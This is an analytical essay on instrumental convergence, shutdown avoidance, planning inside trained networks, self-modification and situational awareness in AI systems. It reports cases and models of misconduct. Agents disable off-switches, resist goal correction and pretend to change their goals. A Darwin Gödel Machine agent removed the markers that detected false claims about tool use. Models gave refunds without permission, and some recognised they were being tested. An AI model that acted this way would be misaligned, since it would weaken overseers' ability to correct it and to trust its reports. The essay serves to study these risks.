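The main argument works by swapping rewards. In an example from Thorstad, shutdown is worth 3, the best states on the left are worth 2 and the best on the right are worth 1, so the agent shuts down. If shutdown and one of the right-hand states swap rewards, the agent goes right. Every goal that favours shutdown over the right-hand room can be paired in this way with one that favours the right-hand room, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour going right as favour shutting down.

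*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that, for agents that optimise for long-run average reward, at least three-quarters of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown in this graph. Shutdown is only one of the four states where the agent could settle permanently. In the video game Pac-Man, which has far more such states, perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best to die immediately.

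This tendency depends partly on looking ahead. An agent that considers only its next reward is equally likely to go left or right, because it compares the two entrances and ignores the rooms behind them.

Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend beyond optimal agents and finite environments, but they haven't proved this. They count every arrangement of the rewards equally, although they acknowledge some may be much more likely in practice. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

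Thorstad's best objection is to how the argument counts states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states, it would contain the best place to settle for about 97% of random goals. The same reasoning would then predict that most agents go there and stay, so the danger would be easy to remove. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would value the 97 states alike because they are practically the same. But then we can't conclude much from shutdown being one state and the alternatives being many until we know which differences between states the agent cares about.

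### Desires drawn at random

Gallow's model in *Instrumental Divergence* lets agents care about what they do as well as what results. An outcome in the model includes the agent's actions, so an agent could dislike having tampered with a switch even if everything else turned out the same. Gallow then assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's desires. Its desire for each outcome has the same expected strength, is equally likely to be above or below that by any given amount, and tells us nothing about its desire for any other outcome.

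Under these assumptions, a rational agent facing a one-off choice is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. If its only options were to disable its switch or leave it alone, it would have a 50% chance of choosing each. With three options, it would have at least a 25% chance of choosing each.

Gallow does find three biases. One, if desires also follow a normal distribution, is towards options that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain option averages over many outcomes, so it is less often extreme, and an option needs an extreme value to exceed several others. The effect is modest. In one illustration, three options have chances of being chosen of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Another bias, found in many simple decisions, is towards keeping present desires, which is relevant to self-modification.

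His third bias comes directly from passing values back. Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and taking a prize ends the game. If its desires are random, it has an even chance of preferring the first prize to any particular later one. But a planner compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The first is the best of all ten only one time in ten, so the planner waits nine times in ten. An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start also tends to wait, because most of the possible plans begin with waiting.

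Gallow finds no general bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, despite a one in six chance of death each time. Gallow concludes that the biases he identifies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

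How reassuring this is depends on whether random desires are a good model of real ones. Gallow says it is fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some other desire, but he sets the objection aside. Most tasks take time, and Clark (2026) replies in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal requires a period of continued operation, an early shutdown makes the agent less likely to reach it. This holds however common or rare such goals are. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction", and his argument covers only agents that treat their goals as settled and see no benefit in correction.

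Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. The switch example has the same structure. Even with a horizon of one step, the agent would gain by removing the danger for free, earning 1 unit instead of 0.9. The incentive exists at every horizon, but it is worth at least two units only when the horizon is seven steps or longer. Clark's argument explains why the agent has the incentive, and the horizon helps determine whether the agent acts on it.

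### When power is worth its price

Tarsney defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. An agent gains power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and choices, that the agent maximises its expected utility, and that its goals concern only the final outcomes. He also assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be among the agent's favourites, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

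"A wider range" could mean several things, and Tarsney proves a different result for each.

| Position A gives more power than B if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | is more likely to choose A |
| every lottery B offers is strictly inside A's range, so A allows an improvement in any direction | is practically certain to choose A |
| A offers everything B offers, and more, after some outcomes swap labels | is at least as likely to choose A, but may be no more likely |
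| B's lotteries are strictly inside A's range after some outcomes swap labels | is more likely to choose A |

These results give some support to the idea that survival is a convergent goal. Destroying an agent leaves it with a single lottery. If it could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does, and normally more. Gallow's agent might care whether it was idle or destroyed, even if the world around it was the same. Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney about survival therefore depends on whether agents care about anything besides their effects on the world. Tarsney thinks that allowing for an aversion to seeking power would rule out any certainty, but that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it.

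He also proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions by power and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please and likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, because eliminating the outcome it dislikes guarantees one it likes, compared with a probability of 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please and likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where it can get that outcome with a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

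The two plans in the switch example can't be ranked by power, because neither offers everything the other does, even after outcomes swap labels. With a horizon of seven steps, leaving the switch alone gives a 48% chance of collecting all seven units, while disabling it guarantees five but rules out seven. The better plan therefore depends on the agent's exact goal. Leaving the switch alone is the only way to collect all seven units, but disabling it is better for collecting at least five, as in the earlier example. Both goals require the agent to keep running. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and this case shows why. If promoting a goal means raising its probability, disabling the switch promotes the goal of collecting at least five units but makes collecting all seven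 impossible.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this difficulty because it includes everything else an agent could have. No agent in Tarsney's model would prefer another position to it, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent might give up a great deal or take large risks to get such power, unless it already expects to do well without it. Tarsney thinks the theory may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for that much control and trying for it is dangerous.

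An agent can gain power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any other's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, which is also when people would most want to use an off-switch.

### Plans inside trained networks

These theorems are about ideal agents, which by definition always act on the best plan. Some AI systems plan because their designers built in a search. DeepMind's MuZero, for instance, uses a model of its environment to try out possible moves and selects the ones with the best long-run results. A trained network that outputs a move without a built-in search might do something similar internally, or it might rely on many learned habits. The agents in the earlier selection example disabled their switches without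 planning, and someone who watched them only in their usual surroundings could easily mistake them for planners.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition is close to Carlsmith's agentic planning, and researchers can look for each condition inside a network.

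In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural-network chess engine. They switched off its built-in search and studied only the network that suggests moves. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

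They then altered each puzzle slightly, in a way that affected Leela but had little effect on the weaker version, and copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered puzzle into the network as it worked on the original. Leela plays the first and third moves of each puzzle, and the opponent plays the second. Replacing the activity for the square where the piece would land on the third move lowered the probability of the correct first move far more than doing the same for most other squares. On average, the effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A simple classifier could predict the third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

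This is strong evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose its present one in at least some positions, though Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it always does. Their sample overrepresents puzzles with sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent didn't reply on the square Leela had just moved to.

Bush and colleagues found more complete evidence in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, so thinking ahead helps. The agent was not given an explicit model of the game, but simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could predict which way it would next push a box off each square. They did this much better than classifiers given only the board.

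These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one case it began with an appealing route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's behavior by altering the plans inside the network. The plans also emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. That benefit alone would be weak evidence, since other mechanisms could produce it, but together with the interventions it makes a good case that all three conditions hold.

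Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a more limited kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it wrote one that led up to "green". The model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the experiment gives stronger evidence that the model forms and follows plans than that it compares their consequences.

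Later work suggests that Leela's look-ahead is more extensive than it first appeared, but has less influence on its moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and represents several lines of play, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned priors, its general expectations about which moves are good, override its look-ahead. If so, a network can do some planning and still choose its move by habit. A system may therefore not follow a plan that a test finds inside it, and may be able to plan even if a test shows only habitual behaviour.

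### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can handle. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

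GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR's January 2026 table listed GPT-5 at 214 minutes, although a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

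A 16-hour time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how far ahead the model plans. A task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of reading and typing, even if it never requires looking far ahead. A hard chess position may take a person only a few minutes but require them to calculate many moves ahead.

A model's time horizon can also rise just because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of ten-minute steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing falls to 50% after about 6.6 steps, or 66 minutes. At 99% per step, this happens after about 69 steps, or 11.5 hours. Its time horizon has grown more than tenfold, though it may plan no further ahead than before.

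Planning further ahead probably does help with long tasks, so a rising time horizon is some evidence of better planning. But testers can't use it to determine whether a model counts six steps or seven when it weighs an immediate loss against a later gain. They could measure this more directly with a harmless version of the switch problem. They would tell the model that each step carries a 0.1 chance of ending the task, offer to remove that risk in exchange for two units, and lengthen the task until the model accepts. A model that counts every step and aims only to maximize its expected total should first accept when the task reaches seven steps.

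## Self-modification

Some actions available to a planner may change the planner itself. A robot with arms could damage its own circuits, and a program that can run commands may be able to edit its own files. To evaluate such an action, the planner has to predict what it will do afterwards, when it may be running different code or pursuing a different goal.

### What a system can change

Arguments about AI risk rely on several different kinds of change.

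| What changes | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or memory | An agent saves a script, or notes on what worked, and uses them later | Unsafe habits build up after developers have finished testing |
| Code or weights | An agent rewrites the program that runs it, or trains on examples it wrote | The system damages itself or outgrows its safeguards |
| Goals | An agent replaces the rule it uses to score outcomes | The agent swaps its goal for an easier one, or resists when people try to correct it |
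| A successor | A system designs or trains a new system | Improvements compound, as in Chalmers's argument |

Building a successor isn't strictly self-modification, since the builder stays as it was, but the builder still has to ask whether the new system will serve its goal. (AI research could also improve AI without any system modifying itself, as Drexler argues.)

Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable agent to welcome better tools, code and successors but to resist changes to its final goals, so it might change nearly everything about itself except those goals.

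Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined this expectation mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They distinguish changes to an agent's policy from changes to its utility function. For any policy, one can write a utility function that assigns the highest utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose. Changing the utility function can therefore produce any change in future behaviour that changing the policy can.

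Their definition of self-modification leaves out ordinary learning. A program that gets better at a game by following a fixed learning rule keeps the same policy, because a policy maps everything the program has experienced to its next action. For the same reason, an agent that consults its own notes isn't modifying itself, as long as a fixed program determines what it writes down and how it uses the notes. The theorems therefore apply most directly to changes in an agent's code and goals.

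### Three ways to value a change

In the model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can modify itself in any way at any time. Real agents have less freedom, but Everitt and colleagues reason that if an agent with complete freedom does not modify itself, more limited agents won't either.

Let h′ be everything that will have happened once the agent has acted and the environment has responded. The utility function u gives h′ a score between 0 and 1, E averages over the possible responses, and V(h′) is the value of all later steps, which the discount rate γ reduces. The agent can calculate Q, the value of an action, in three ways:

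- *Hedonistic:* Q = E[u_new(h′) + γ·V(h′)]. The agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step.
- *Ignorant:* Q = E[u_now(h′) + γ·V(h′)]. The agent scores every step with its present utility function, and assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions.
- *Realistic:* Q = E[u_now(h′) + γ·V_new(h′)]. The agent also scores every step with its present utility function, but predicts what it will do under the policy it is about to adopt.

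A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that assigns the maximum utility to everything. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, using the bug gives a total utility of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible, and the agent's chess moves no longer affect its utility. The theorem that switching is optimal also holds for a version of this agent that correctly predicts its future policy.

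An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they change the agent, so it might adopt a terrible policy or wreck its own computer by accident. Even a very capable system could have this flaw. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence, but it appears to be ignorant because its formula has no term for changes to AIXI itself.

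A realistic agent makes only safe changes to itself. If its initial policy is the best one by its own calculation, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by the original utility function. A chess-playing agent, for example, might rewrite its code to run faster, but not in a way that makes it play worse. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, so a new policy could still contain bad instructions for situations the agent never encounters.

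An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense. Their result is more useful because an agent might pick any of its optimal policies.

They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. The first requirement is a matter of prediction, so a better world model could help the agent meet it. Better forecasts won't help with the second, which depends on how the agent scores outcomes. A hedonistic agent may know exactly what will happen if it rewrites its goal, and rewrite it for that reason.

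### Rewriting the counter

The switch example with a horizon of seven steps illustrates the difference. Suppose the agent scores itself with a counter that shows 1 for each unit it earns. Its third option is to rewrite the counter so that it shows 10 at every step whatever happens. After that, nothing the agent does can affect its score, so it produces nothing. Rewriting takes no time, so the agent could combine it with either of its other plans.

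| Agent | Expected total if it rewrites the counter | Best expected total if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 70 | 5 | Rewrites the counter |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0 | 5 | Refuses, and disables the switch |

The hedonistic agent scores the future by its rewritten goal, so it counts 10 for each of seven steps. The realistic agent uses its present goal of earning units and correctly predicts that it would earn none. The ignorant agent also uses its present goal, but wrongly predicts that it would disable the switch and keep earning units as before.

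The hedonistic agent resists shutdown only if shutdown stops the counter. If the counter keeps showing 10 after the operators switch the agent off, the agent has no reason to disable the switch. If the counter stops when the agent does, the agent expects only about 47 and can raise this to 70 by also disabling the switch. Everitt and colleagues call the result a "survival agent" and regard it as the worst case because it cares only about staying on to enjoy its score and could be hard to stop.

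The realistic agent isn't safe for its operators either, since it still disables the switch. The theorem shows that the agent's changes to itself don't harm its original goal, which is little help if developers got that goal wrong. Suppose that once the switch is disabled, the operators plan to replace the counter after step 3 with one that rewards different work. The agent would lose four units by its present goal, so it would give up anything less than four to stop them. With a horizon of 20 steps, it would give up anything less than 17.

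Everitt and colleagues point out two similar problems. If developers want an agent's goal to change as it learns more about what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring unfamiliar actions, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its evidence. For example, a chess agent that keeps its goal could still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

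### When a goal favours its own replacement

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may sometimes have a reason to change it. For instance, storing a goal takes resources. Suppose an agent uses resources worth 0.1 units to store a part of its utility function that has a 1% chance of affecting a decision worth 5 units. Storing that part is worth only 0.05 units, so the agent does better to delete it. Bostrom lists this as one exception to goal preservation. His other exceptions include an agent that wants to become the sort of agent that values compassion, and one that wants to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are. He thinks people sometimes willingly change their final goals too. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even though they don't yet.

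*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the exception about promises. In its simplest case, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose, using my own figures, that Alice's help is worth 3 units to the AI and giving the reward loses it 1. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to keep the reward. Alice therefore doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help, and the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise loses it 2 units, Alice knows it will give the reward, so she helps. The AI then ends up with 2 units by its original goal.

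This requires that Alice can at least partly see the AI's goal and that the AI cares how she treats it. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than everyone else would keep its goal, while one facing a few powerful rivals would probably change it somewhat. They expect that if there were many equally strong AIs, all close to the edge of survival, each would give up nearly all of its original goal in favour of one that makes others treat it well. The last prediction is speculative, but the basic point about promises is sound.

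The case of Alice doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment's response never depends on how an agent has modified itself, but Alice's response does. In both cases, the agent judges the modification by its current goal.

In the switch example, operators could use this exception. Suppose they offer never to use the switch if the agent adopts a goal that devotes one of its seven steps to work they choose. The agent expects 6 units, measured by its present goal, if it accepts and 5 if it disables the switch, so it accepts. If they asked for three steps, it would expect only 4 from accepting and would refuse. But it would get 7 by pretending to change its goal and continuing to pursue its present one, so the offer works only if the operators can check that the goal has changed.

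### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to keep its goals. They claim that when an agent abandons a goal, it doesn't fail to take any means required by a goal it has.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she doesn't paint, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. She never seems to neglect a goal while she has it.

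An obvious objection is that Marian makes a mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it, so pressing the button is a necessary means to her goal. Southan and his coauthors agree that it would normally be irrational to ensure now that you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it is no longer trying to achieve it.

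A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the article responds that people are irrational when they neglect the necessary means, not when they eventually fail. I think the critic is right. If Marian had thrown away the second day's paint, she would have been irrational when she threw it away, and it isn't clear why throwing away the goal should be different. Another way to resist the argument comes from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, who, according to Andreou (2023), thinks someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If so, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she makes no mistake on either of them.

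Other commenters ask which sum the agent maximises. Let V₀ be its present goal, and let Vₜ and sₜ be its goal and the state of the world at time t. An agent that maximises the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ) has a reason to protect its goal, whereas one that maximises the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ) would rather adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, much as the hedonistic agent does. Southan replies that the article assumes neither of these and makes no prediction about what AI systems will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational.

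This claim is narrower than the article's title suggests. If having a goal doesn't commit an agent to keeping it, then skill at reasoning isn't enough to show that a system will resist changes to its goals. We also need to know how the system evaluates its possible futures. Southan finds it plausible that developers will build systems that protect their goals, partly because humans and some current AI systems seem to do so. That is a claim about the propensities of particular systems, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to say something about almost any intelligent agent.

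### Why it is hard to trust a successor

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows what each change will do to it. In practice, an agent would have to work this out, which is especially hard for the most useful changes. If an agent could predict every move its modified version would make, it could make those moves itself and wouldn't need the modification.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. This requirement is very safe if the machine's axioms are true, but the machine could leave good rewrites unused because it can't prove they are good.

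In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a deeper difficulty with relying on proof. It arises when an agent wants to build a successor that reasons as it does:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Building a successor is one such action.
2. The successor follows the same rule, so it will do something only if it can prove from T that doing so is safe.
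3. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, but it knows there will be a proof from T for each action. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove the general claim that if T proves an action is safe, the action really is safe.
4. According to Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when T already proves X. The agent therefore can't establish the general claim. It has to check the successor's actions one at a time, and it doesn't know what they will be.

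To see why, let X be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, the claim "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent, or free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

The agent could avoid the obstacle by building a successor with weaker axioms. If it reasons with T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can only approve one with still weaker axioms. An agent that wanted 49 generations, as in the earlier example of a hundredfold rise, would have to begin with 49 such assumptions and give up one with each successor. Its descendants would need to become better designers while reasoning from weaker and weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss several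 partial solutions but don't regard the problem as solved.

The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. Developers today usually test important software instead, and release it when they are confident enough. An AI could do the same, but small risks add up over a long chain of successors. If each generation has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives 49 generations is 0.99^49, or about 61%. An agent that cared about its goal might therefore build fewer successors than Chalmers's argument assumes, or spend much of its effort checking them.

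### Systems that edit themselves

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent running on an existing language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent analyzes its failures on a coding test and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

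The agents changed their tools and working methods, for example by making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the results don't show that a model can make itself more intelligent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent did all the editing, however good the later agents became. In the other, there was no archive, so each version had to build on the one before. Both did worse than the full system. The first control's result suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving coding agents. Chalmers's argument depends on a relation of this kind, although 80 rounds on two tests can't show that it would hold for long or that the gains would be proportionate.

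One run went wrong in a way that resembles rewriting the counter. The researchers had asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. This could have happened without the agent changing its goal or planning to cheat, because a system that keeps whatever scores well will also keep edits that break the scoring. The researchers found the change because they had kept a record of every edit. They also ran the agents in isolated environments.

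The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by a team that includes Schmidhuber, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. The system therefore chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants have done so far. The finding is a reason for caution about the result of the editing control. Coding skill seems to help an agent improve other coding agents, but not reliably enough to use one as a measure of the other.

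*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that changes its own weights by writing training examples based on a passage and then training on them. It then answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Training on examples written by the larger model GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%, so the model had learned to write examples that suited its own training. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

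Changes to memory are much easier to make, and can affect safety even when nobody intends them to. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested eleven models on forty cases in four fields. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. Another AI model then judged whether its response was unsafe, for example because it offered a refund without permission. These are averages over the eleven models, calculated from the published results:

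| Field | Unsafe without the memory | Unsafe with it | Unsafe with it and a safety warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Each field has only about ten cases, so a single case changes a model's rate by about ten percentage points. In customer service, however, ten of the eleven models went from 10% or less to at least 90%, an increase far too large to be chance. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without the memory, so the change depends on a model's propensities as well as on what its memory contains.

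The models had learned from their records that refunds please customers, and applied this where they shouldn't have. They resemble the ignorant agent more than the hedonistic one, because nothing suggests that they predicted how the memory would affect their later choices. This may not count as self-modification under the strict definition that Everitt and colleagues use. Developers could still miss the change in behavior if they test a model before it has accumulated memories.

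Liu and colleagues also let models collect tools. When a model could save a tool and reuse it for a similar but more sensitive task, the result was unsafe in 24% to 56% of 25 cases. When a model could search for code online and found a repository containing malicious code, it used that code in 82% to 95% of 371 cases. Neither happened before the models could collect tools, presumably because they had no opportunity. A warning reduced the use of malicious code from 95% to 3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 83% for ByteDance's Doubao model. In a separate experiment, agents changed their own settings after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but this didn't appear to make them less safe.

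### AI work on AI research

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which is the closest real equivalent to a system designing its successor. Most of the figures on this practice come from the companies themselves.

| Source | Finding | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Anthropic |
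| Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026) | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) | OpenAI has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days | OpenAI |
| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) | Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results | Independent researchers |

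People still supervise this work. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work even when a human oversees it, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two cases, too few to show how often agents fail, but their result suggests that the engineering is easier for current systems than producing research that experts accept.

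None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. A model can write most of a company's code while people spend just as long deciding what to build and checking the results. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

Even if the effect is modest now, it could be large later. As with Thorstad's bottlenecks, the part that can't speed up sets the limit, so automating 95% of the work instead of 90% would double the speed of research. The maximum speed therefore depends on the last few percent, including the time spent running experiments and deciding whether to trust the results.

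## Situational awareness and the safety thresholds built on it

Situational awareness is a system's ability to know what it is and what circumstances it is in, and to use that knowledge in decisions. A system that edits its own settings needs some of this knowledge, because it has to know that the settings exist and are its own.

One of Google DeepMind's tests requires all three parts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test, in which a settings file severely limits how much text an agent can write at a time, but the agent's task requires more. To succeed, the agent must know that it is a program with settings, notice that one of them is limiting its output, and change it. A model that can explain text limits well when asked could still fail by repeatedly writing answers that get cut off.

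In the switch example, the agent needs some knowledge of the switch, which is part of what Yudkowsky calls "big-picture strategic awareness", but it doesn't need to be certain that the switch exists. Suppose it knows that many similar systems have off-switches, but not whether it has one. Working normally for seven steps yields an expected 4.70 units if there is a switch and 7 if there isn't. Spending two of those steps looking for a switch and disabling any it finds leaves 5 units in either case. The agent therefore tampers only if it is at least 87% sure that the switch exists. With a horizon of 20 steps, the threshold falls to 17%, so an agent that plans further ahead can act on much weaker knowledge of itself.

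In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the *Situational Awareness Dataset*, an early attempt to measure situational awareness. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. In some, models have to recognise text they wrote or predict their own behaviour. In others, they have to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. All 16 language models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores. These questions prompt a model to think about itself, whereas an agent at work has to think of the relevant fact unprompted.

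Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, tested models as agents instead. Their eleven situational awareness challenges, including the one with the settings file, often require a model to realise that it can give itself more ways to act. They found no concerning levels of situational awareness in the leading models in the study.

### Recognising a test

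A model that understands its circumstances may also notice that someone is testing it. Google found some transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly knew it was a language model in an artificial environment. In an easier version of the settings challenge, the model wrote that the task was probably a test of whether it could change its own constraints. In another challenge, it considered repairing a calculator that gave wrong answers. It reasoned, however, that the usual approach in such environments is to stick with the tool provided, because a later check might depend on the calculator's odd answers.

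This is awkward for testers, because the calculator challenge is itself a test of situational awareness. If a model leaves the calculator broken because it has guessed that the environment is artificial, its situational awareness may lower its score. Google found no examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to avoid looking dangerous, but a model's score can be misleadingly low even without sandbagging.

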